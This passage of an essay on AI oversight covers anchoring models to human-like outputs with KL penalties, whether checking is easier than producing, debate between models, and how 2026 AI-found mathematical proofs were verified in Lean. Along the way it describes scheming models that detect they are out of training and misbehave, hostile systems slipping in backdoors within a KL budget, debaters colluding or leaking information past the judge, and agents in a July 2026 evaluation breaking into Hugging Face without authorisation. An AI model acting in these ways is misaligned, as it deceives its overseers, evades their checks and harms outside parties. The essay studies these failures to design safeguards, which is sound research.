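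Pfau and Irving answered that most rules have nothing to do with safety. Bob would do better with rules about ordinary features of an answer, such as which paper it draws on, if Alice is harmless. If she has a hidden aim, he would pick rules that catch whatever she favours, which would make it hard for her to serve that aim across many tasks.

They distinguished preventing such coordination from keeping the total probability of harm low. Keeping that probability low requires many rules that only harmless outputs satisfy, and they doubted that this condition holds for backdoors in code. If the theory holds in practice, the game could therefore be useful against an adviser who has to omit the same things for months. It offers little protection where a single backdoor is enough to do harm.

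Greenblatt preferred anchoring the AI to human-like outputs. A person would take over at any point in an AI's answer and continue it as effectively and safely as they could. Developers would train a model to imitate these continuations, then penalise the main system for its KL divergence from that model. This would discourage choices that look very strange to a human, whatever their purpose.

*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains why the people have to continue text that the AI began. A model that imitates humans makes mistakes that it can recognise afterwards. For example, a model trained on human-written functions that are all exactly 100 lines long may write one of 103 lines and then notice the error. A scheming model could infer from such a mistake that no human wrote the text, conclude that it is no longer in training,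 and start to misbehave. This inference is harder to make if the model's training includes human continuations of AI-written text.

Pfau and Irving agreed that a penalty for departing from an imitator would be worth having. But they said Greenblatt's method was "bottlenecked past human capability level" and would need a steady supply of new human work. They were considering AI systems that do AI research at or above human level, and did not want to assume that people were capable enough or that human time was cheap. The write-up of Greenblatt's ideas also concedes that imitation cannot discover new ways of reasoning and that developers may need reinforcement learning to compete.

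This is again the argument that anchoring makes AI less competitive. The penalty may even be larger for the useful idea than for the sabotage, because a weakness that half of all programmers would write by accident incurs a penalty of at most 0.7 nats, while a one-in-a-million idea incurs 13.8.

### Anchoring only the open choices

A developer could instead exempt whatever the verifier has checked and anchor only the rest. A system whose outputs all pass has to diverge somewhat from the human prior just to solve the problem. Its KL divergence from the filtered prior, which is the human prior restricted to outputs that pass, measures only how selective it is among solutions, so the developer can penalise only that divergence.

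Suppose one program in a million is correct, and one correct program in 1,000 contains a backdoor. An ordinary budget of 15 nats is enough to make a correct program certain, but it would also let a hostile system produce a backdoored one about 75% of the time. That rate can be reduced without making a correct program harder to reach. If every output has to pass the verifier and the system may move only 0.1 nats from the filtered prior, the maximum rate is just under 4%. A cap that lets no accepted program become more than twice as likely as under the filtered prior would lower it to 0.2%.

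The filtered prior is hard to determine when nobody has ever produced a solution. A developer can approximate it by taking the key idea from the powerful system and having a person or a trusted weaker model write the rest. Someone who could never have invented an algorithm can often still write ordinary code for it. Greenblatt's continuations would suit this well because they already start from AI-written text.

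The approach assumes that the idea is harmless and that only the details need an anchor. That assumption fails for a molecule that cures a disease but causes cancer ten years later. The approach also leaves ordinary human errors as common as they are in human work, and some, such as insecure code, can be frequent.

Unfamiliar but safer details may become rare as well. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* examines training in which verified answers earn equal rewards, and attributes the loss of variety to the objective itself. If the reference model writes the usual program a thousand times as often as a more secure one, and both earn the same reward, a system trained to the optimum of a KL-penalized objective will keep that ratio. Anchoring the open choices is therefore most useful against deliberate sabotage, and should be combined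 with a direct check for known dangers.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The dispute over how much a direct check can achieve is older. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot check the outputs that would matter most. He had in mind plans for "pivotal" acts, such as one that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He argued that such a plan would have to rely on facts about the world that people do not know, or they could have made it themselves, so they could not work out all its effects. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

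Paul Christiano replied the same year, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every domain. He also rejected the focus on a single decisive act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions to research, and that people could learn from experiments and failures along the way.

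The air conditioner partly supports both of them. A medieval builder could have assembled it and confirmed that it worked by feeling the cold air, but would not have known to ask whether the gas inside was poisonous. Christiano's claim also concerns only relative difficulty, while safety requires that people can actually find hidden flaws. Finding one may be a thousand times easier than designing the machine and still be too hard for any person.

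John Wentworth disputed the comparison itself in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He thinks most of the goods in his house are worse than they need to be in ways a buyer would not notice, so the makers have no reason to improve them. If he hires someone to write a program in C, he cannot easily tell whether it has security holes. Formal verification would require him to state exactly what he wants, which may take as much work as writing the program. He also describes a product that fails if any of 100 workers makes a mistake, where a worker may not know whether their own part caused the failure.

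One reader objected that when they researched popular products, they mostly found clever features they had not appreciated, and that a buyer needs only something good enough. Another pointed out that a mathematical proof is far easier to check than a physical system such as an air conditioner. A third was less worried about work that confuses a reviewer, because the reviewer can reject it or ask for an explanation. The risky cases are those where the reviewer is confident but wrong, which this reader thought would be rare with a good reviewer.

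One reader supported Wentworth by noting that people who write their own code can stay within what they understand, whereas a reviewer has to deal with whatever someone else has written. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* makes the related point that reviewing can be hard to divide among people. Many reviewers can each check one step of a formal proof, but an informal argument may use concepts that a reviewer can learn only by reading the whole thing, so someone who sees a small piece cannot judge it.

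The security benchmark is good evidence for Wentworth's example of the C program, since a customer who tested only the features would have accepted most of the vulnerable code. It also gives Christiano some support, because once an expert knew which attack to try, a short test showed whether a program resisted it. Checking was hard mainly because the customer did not know which attacks to test.

### Using one model to check another

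Debate is an attempt to solve that problem. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each with a reason to point out the other's errors, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Greenblatt thought such criticism could deal with much of the exploitable search problem, provided people recognise a flaw once someone shows it to them. It would not help with flaws so subtle that people can't recognise them even after an explanation.

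In theory, debate greatly extends what a weak judge can verify. If the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the problem, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against concluding that people could supervise models on all such problems, and argues that research should focus on what models can learn through debate.

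Results with real judges are more modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy the most, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

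Guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6% is far below the reliability that rare solutions require. Replacing the human judges with AI judges did not consistently help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. The statements also had known answers, and none of the debates were about a deliberately hidden danger.

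Debate does seem to have an advantage over a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments many judges went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent has a strong reason to bring up. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary feedback from an AI judge, but they also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier research compared four oversight games and found that debate was the most successful for a given gap in skill, but that success fell in all four as the supervised system became stronger.

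Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to cooperate against their judge. An AI that designs a dangerous machine could offer a share of the gains to the AI that checks the design. This objection is weak for current models unless they share a hidden aim, but such cooperation is hard to rule out among much more capable ones.

Debaters can also exploit their choice among honest arguments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win honestly with many different arguments, and can choose which true claims to make, how to frame them, and in what order. They analyse a form of debate in which one side estimates a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any estimate that is too far off. The estimating side can therefore shift its estimates slightly without losing. Each shift reveals a little about an unrelated matter, and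 the total revealed grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland, Zhu and Xue propose having the opponent look for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this particular strategy but gives the judge more work.

### Which outputs people can check for safety

How far a developer can safely loosen an anchor depends on what kind of output they want. Formal proofs are the best case. If people chose the theorem's statement in advance, they can discard the proof unread once a sound checker accepts it. They then learn only that the theorem is true, so the system cannot use its choice of lemmas to send a message or persuade anyone. Some theorems may be dangerous to know, such as one that gives a fast way to break common encryption, but people can usually see that from the statement before they ask for a proof.

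Short designs that people can test in isolation come next. The formula for a small molecule leaves little room for hidden choices, and chemists can make a few milligrams, try it on cells and animals, and stop if something goes wrong. These tests can still miss a harm that takes ten years to appear or affects one patient in 10,000. Isolation is much less dependable for anything that can reproduce, so an engineered virus does not belong in this group even if its genome is short.

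Large software is harder to check. The benchmark's largest tasks required about 4,100 lines of code on average, and each task's specification left many choices open. Wu and colleagues found that agents avoided memory errors most often, which a programmer can prevent by checking the nearby code. Agents wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts at tasks involving memory errors, but in under 1% of attempts at tasks where the program had to withhold private information. Deciding what to withhold requires understanding who will use the program and why.

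Having several models work on the same task may catch more flaws. At least one of the six agents wrote secure, working code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best single agent. But all six failed on the other 56%, and when there is a secure version, someone still has to identify it.

Strategic advice is the hardest to check. A government or a laboratory may follow a plan only once, and learn years later whether it was good. The harm may lie in what the adviser left out, and the advice can change the judgement of the person checking it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds similar problems in AI safety research, where a system has to draw the right conclusion from experiments that measure only a rough substitute for what matters. Developers could train on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, or divide hard tasks into parts that people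 can judge, but both methods have unsolved problems. The paper suggests testing models on research that people completed after the models' training data ends, so that the answer is known but was not in the training data.

AI systems have done well on safety research that has a clear measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had them work on ten kinds of misbehaviour that benchmarks or automated audits can detect, but warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research.

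Developers can sometimes ask for an output that is easier to check. They could request candidate molecules instead of a plan for curing a disease, or a small core with a proof that it never reveals private data instead of a large program. But an agent that acts while it searches could still do harm before it has anything to submit. And some of the most valuable superhuman results, such as advice on how to govern a new technology, may have no checkable form.

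## Superhuman results from frontier systems

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the professional commentators, and the program went on to win. AlphaGo included a model trained to predict human moves, which gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. This makes the move an early example of a valuable output in the tail with a measured probability. Excluding moves with a probability below 1 in 1,000 would have removed it, and a quantilizer choosing from the top thousandth of human-like moves would have played it at most one time in ten. AlphaGo could choose it because it also looked ahead and estimated its chance of winning from the positions it reached. This search took place only inside the program, so the bad lines of play it considered harmed nobody.

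In 2026, AI systems resolved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The rules of proof are as strict as those of Go, but it is much harder than in Go to estimate how unlikely these results were under the human prior.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then undo it everywhere.

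On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map of three variables for which this is false. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, with work that led to the map. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from that output which input produced it. Anyone can check these three inputs by hand with school arithmetic.

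Several groups also checked the map by computer. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle, a different proof checker from Lean, to prove that the determinant is −2, that the three inputs share an output, and that the map has no polynomial inverse. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension, but made no claim about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. Because two separate proof checkers and a hand calculation agree, a software bug is very unlikely to explain the result.

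Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao explained that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel for the determinant of such a map to be constant. The map is made up of three polynomials, and a general polynomial of the same degree has 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 to adjust. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find the map.

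Brute force is a poor model of how mathematicians work, though, and Tao's explanation of the example uses ideas that algebraists know well. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics split into three linear factors, and any of the three can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs have the same product. The counterexample restricts this multiplication to a carefully chosen three-dimensional slice. Tao found no fully satisfying geometric reason why the slice works, but the rest is fairly natural in hindsight. So the map may have been far more probable under a good human prior than the count of equations suggests, even though no person had found it.

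Mathew told Fortune (2026) that people could check the example but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about it. Checking a result doesn't require such a story, so a verifier can accept results that nobody yet understands.

### What Lean certified

The largest set of results came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer regard these repairs as normal for mathematics at the frontier (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

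An error in one paper of such a collection can carry over into others, because the papers build on one another. One manuscript is on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which concerns whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release. A formal proof removes this risk only if it also covers every result the manuscript depends on.

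About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The three withdrawn manuscripts had none. Barring the bugs described earlier, Lean verifies that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but people still have to check that the statement matches the paper's claim.

Xena gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the faulty version also allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the faulty version is false and can't be proved, so trying to prove it should expose the mistake. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe a worse kind of error. Someone wants to state that every prime above 2 is odd, but the formal version covers only primes equal to 4. Since there are none, the statement is true but worthless, and Lean accepts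 a proof of it. Lean therefore protects well against translations that make a theorem false, but not at all against those that make it empty or too weak.

In the October release, around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or about one in eight, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Xena notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but "checked in Lean" does not cover the headline result for those papers. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

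Comparing the statements is sometimes quick. The release includes a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for error. A mathematician can check the statement and let the computer check the proof.

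Other statements are very long. Axiom Math, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. AI wrote the definitions its statement depends on, which take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The author thinks the proof's success is the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. That is reasonable, since a random slip in a definition would probably make such a precise theorem false. The evidence is weaker when a system can adjust the definitions until a proof goes through.

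Checking also takes some caution and a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the same author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of code. The author put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unknown AI-generated code could in theory delete files. The computer then ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend the author one with 96 processor cores.

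A model can also prove something other than what people asked for. Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the argument, and Claude also wrote a formal proof. A developer committed to accepting only a proof of the original statement would have thrown this result away. Accepting it meant reviewing, after the search, a new statement that the model had already influenced.

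Results without formal proofs have to be checked by people, who make mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published attempts at ten research problems and thought its solution to the second was probably correct. After outside mathematicians commented, it concluded that the solution was wrong. One day was not long enough for people to read the unformalised manuscripts, so the three withdrawals from 722 manuscripts are weak evidence of how many unformalised ones contain errors.

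### Whether the solutions came from the tail

If the human prior gave each of these solutions a probability of one in a million, sampling from it could not have found them at the rate OpenAI reports. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Sampling once per problem would have had about a 1 in 250 chance of solving any of them. The model solved or made progress on 372, or 9.3%. OpenAI describes 63% of these as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems.

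*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens. In that time, a model can try many ideas and discard most of them.

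Even so, blind sampling is a poor explanation for the results. If the model used all 20 million tokens on separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it could make 2,000 attempts. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that any would succeed would be about 0.2%. The solutions cannot have been that rare for the trained model. Training had shifted its distribution so that a single long run often ended in a proof, without anyone having to search the tail of the human prior.

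The ten results that OpenAI announced in August support this. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000, and the model wrote a Lean proof for each one. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, then said the public version of Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. If two companies' models can both find a proof within a day, that proof is not in the tail of either model's outputs. But Fable had an advantage, because somebody had already chosen problems that an AI system could solve.

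It is harder to tell how much of the change came from rewards during training and how much from a better human prior. Rewards would have moved the model away from what people would write, while a better prior would mean that its starting point already included more of what they could write. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that OpenAI began training a new model on August 28, 2026, and that by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 open problems, faster than OpenAI's own mathematicians expected. This shows how quickly the distribution can change, but OpenAI does not say what the model was like when that training began.

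Some of the problems may also have been easier than they looked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Sutherland expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. The base model could assign a fair amount of probability to such a solution even if no person had ever written it down. To test this, a developer would have to draw many samples from the base model, before any reinforcement learning, and count how often it solved the same problems. No one has published such a test for the October release.

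### What is public about anchoring

Outsiders do not know how strongly training anchored these models, or to what. With the October results, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted. Leech and colleagues add that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. None of this shows whether the training objective included a KL penalty, how strong any such penalty was, or whether OpenAI reset the reference policy during training.

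Accounts of earlier models are just as vague. In 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander Wei, who worked on it, told Scientific American that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the behaviour it rewards. His colleague Sheryl Hsu added that the team had let the model think for hours instead of minutes. The Decoder reported criticism that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a general-purpose model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, but that does not show what, if anything, kept it close to human text.

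Several developers now train without a KL penalty, so OpenAI may have too. The results would not prove that it did, because even a fairly small KL budget allows a success rate like the one in October. Making a one-in-a-million proof certain takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence, but raising its probability to 9.3% takes just under one. This is because KL divergence is an average, and most attempts can still end as they would have under the human prior. Actual training would use more, since a model that thinks for hours also comes to write differently in many ways unrelated to the answer.

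The record therefore leaves open whether an anchored system could have produced these proofs, but it does not show that a budget of one nat would be safe. The same budget would let a hostile system raise the probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to 9.3%. In mathematics, a developer can accept nine failures in ten because a wrong proof does no harm, but nobody could accept a catastrophe in one attempt out of eleven.

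### Work without a strong verifier

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, applauded OpenAI's August results but warned against generalising from them. In eWeek's summary of his argument, mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, while cancer research, military strategy and most real decisions do not. One of the OpenAI researchers behind the Olympiad model similarly told Scientific American that later tasks would be more loosely specified and that it would be harder to judge whether the answers were correct.

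Such tasks are also harder to train on. A computer can check a formal proof soon after a model writes it, but a drug trial can take years. A developer training a model to design treatments therefore has to reward something quicker to measure, such as how strongly a molecule binds to its target in a test tube. Training would then move the model's distribution towards molecules that do well on that measure, many of which would not help patients. Success in mathematics therefore may not carry over to medicine.

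### Judging the search as well as the answer

A proof checker examines only the finished proof, not what the system did while searching for it. This matters when the system is an agent that can act on other computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

How often agents do such things can depend on whether they work alone or together. When agents can influence one another, one unusual agent may be enough to change what the rest are likely to do. A developer who tests them one at a time may therefore underestimate the probability of harm.

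An answer can be right even if the agent broke into another organisation's computers to get it. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts at a problem include a break-in. Those attempts succeed half the time, because the break-in gives access to more computing power, and the others succeed 9% of the time. If a perfect verifier checked only the final answers, about 5% of those it accepted would involve a break-in. As in Kwa's game with the Lego tower, selecting for success raises the share of harmful runs whenever the harm makes success more likely.

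Rejecting an answer doesn't undo the harm either. In the same example, 4,000 attempts would include about 40 break-ins, half of them in attempts whose answers the verifier rejected. In best-of-n with plain text, a developer can delete the rejected drafts unread and nothing further happens, but when an agent acts during the search, failed attempts can do harm too. If a solution takes a million attempts to find, and one attempt in 100,000 harms somebody outside, the developer should expect about ten harmful attempts before the first success.

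Developers can limit what an agent can reach, watch its actions as it works, and stop it before it finishes. They could also anchor its actions to human-like ones while leaving its answer free. Mathematicians prove theorems by reading, writing and running calculations, without breaking into other people's computers. An unprecedented proof can come from a series of ordinary actions, so anchoring the actions might barely limit results in mathematics. That would avoid much of the dilemma for tasks where only the text needs to be novel and the danger comes entirely from the agent's actions.

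The July evaluation is a difficult case for such an anchor. The agents were given a cybersecurity task, and human security testers attack computer systems as part of their job. Many of the agents' individual actions may have been quite probable under a model of human testers, but they were wrong because nobody had authorised an attack on that target. An anchor would have to account for who had authorised what, which a model trained to predict human actions may represent poorly. It would also have to cover the whole series of actions as well as each step. Even a well-built anchor of this kind would leave a harder problem for new treatments. Testing a molecule that no person would have proposed is itself an unusual action, and it affects patients before anyone knows whether the answer is right.
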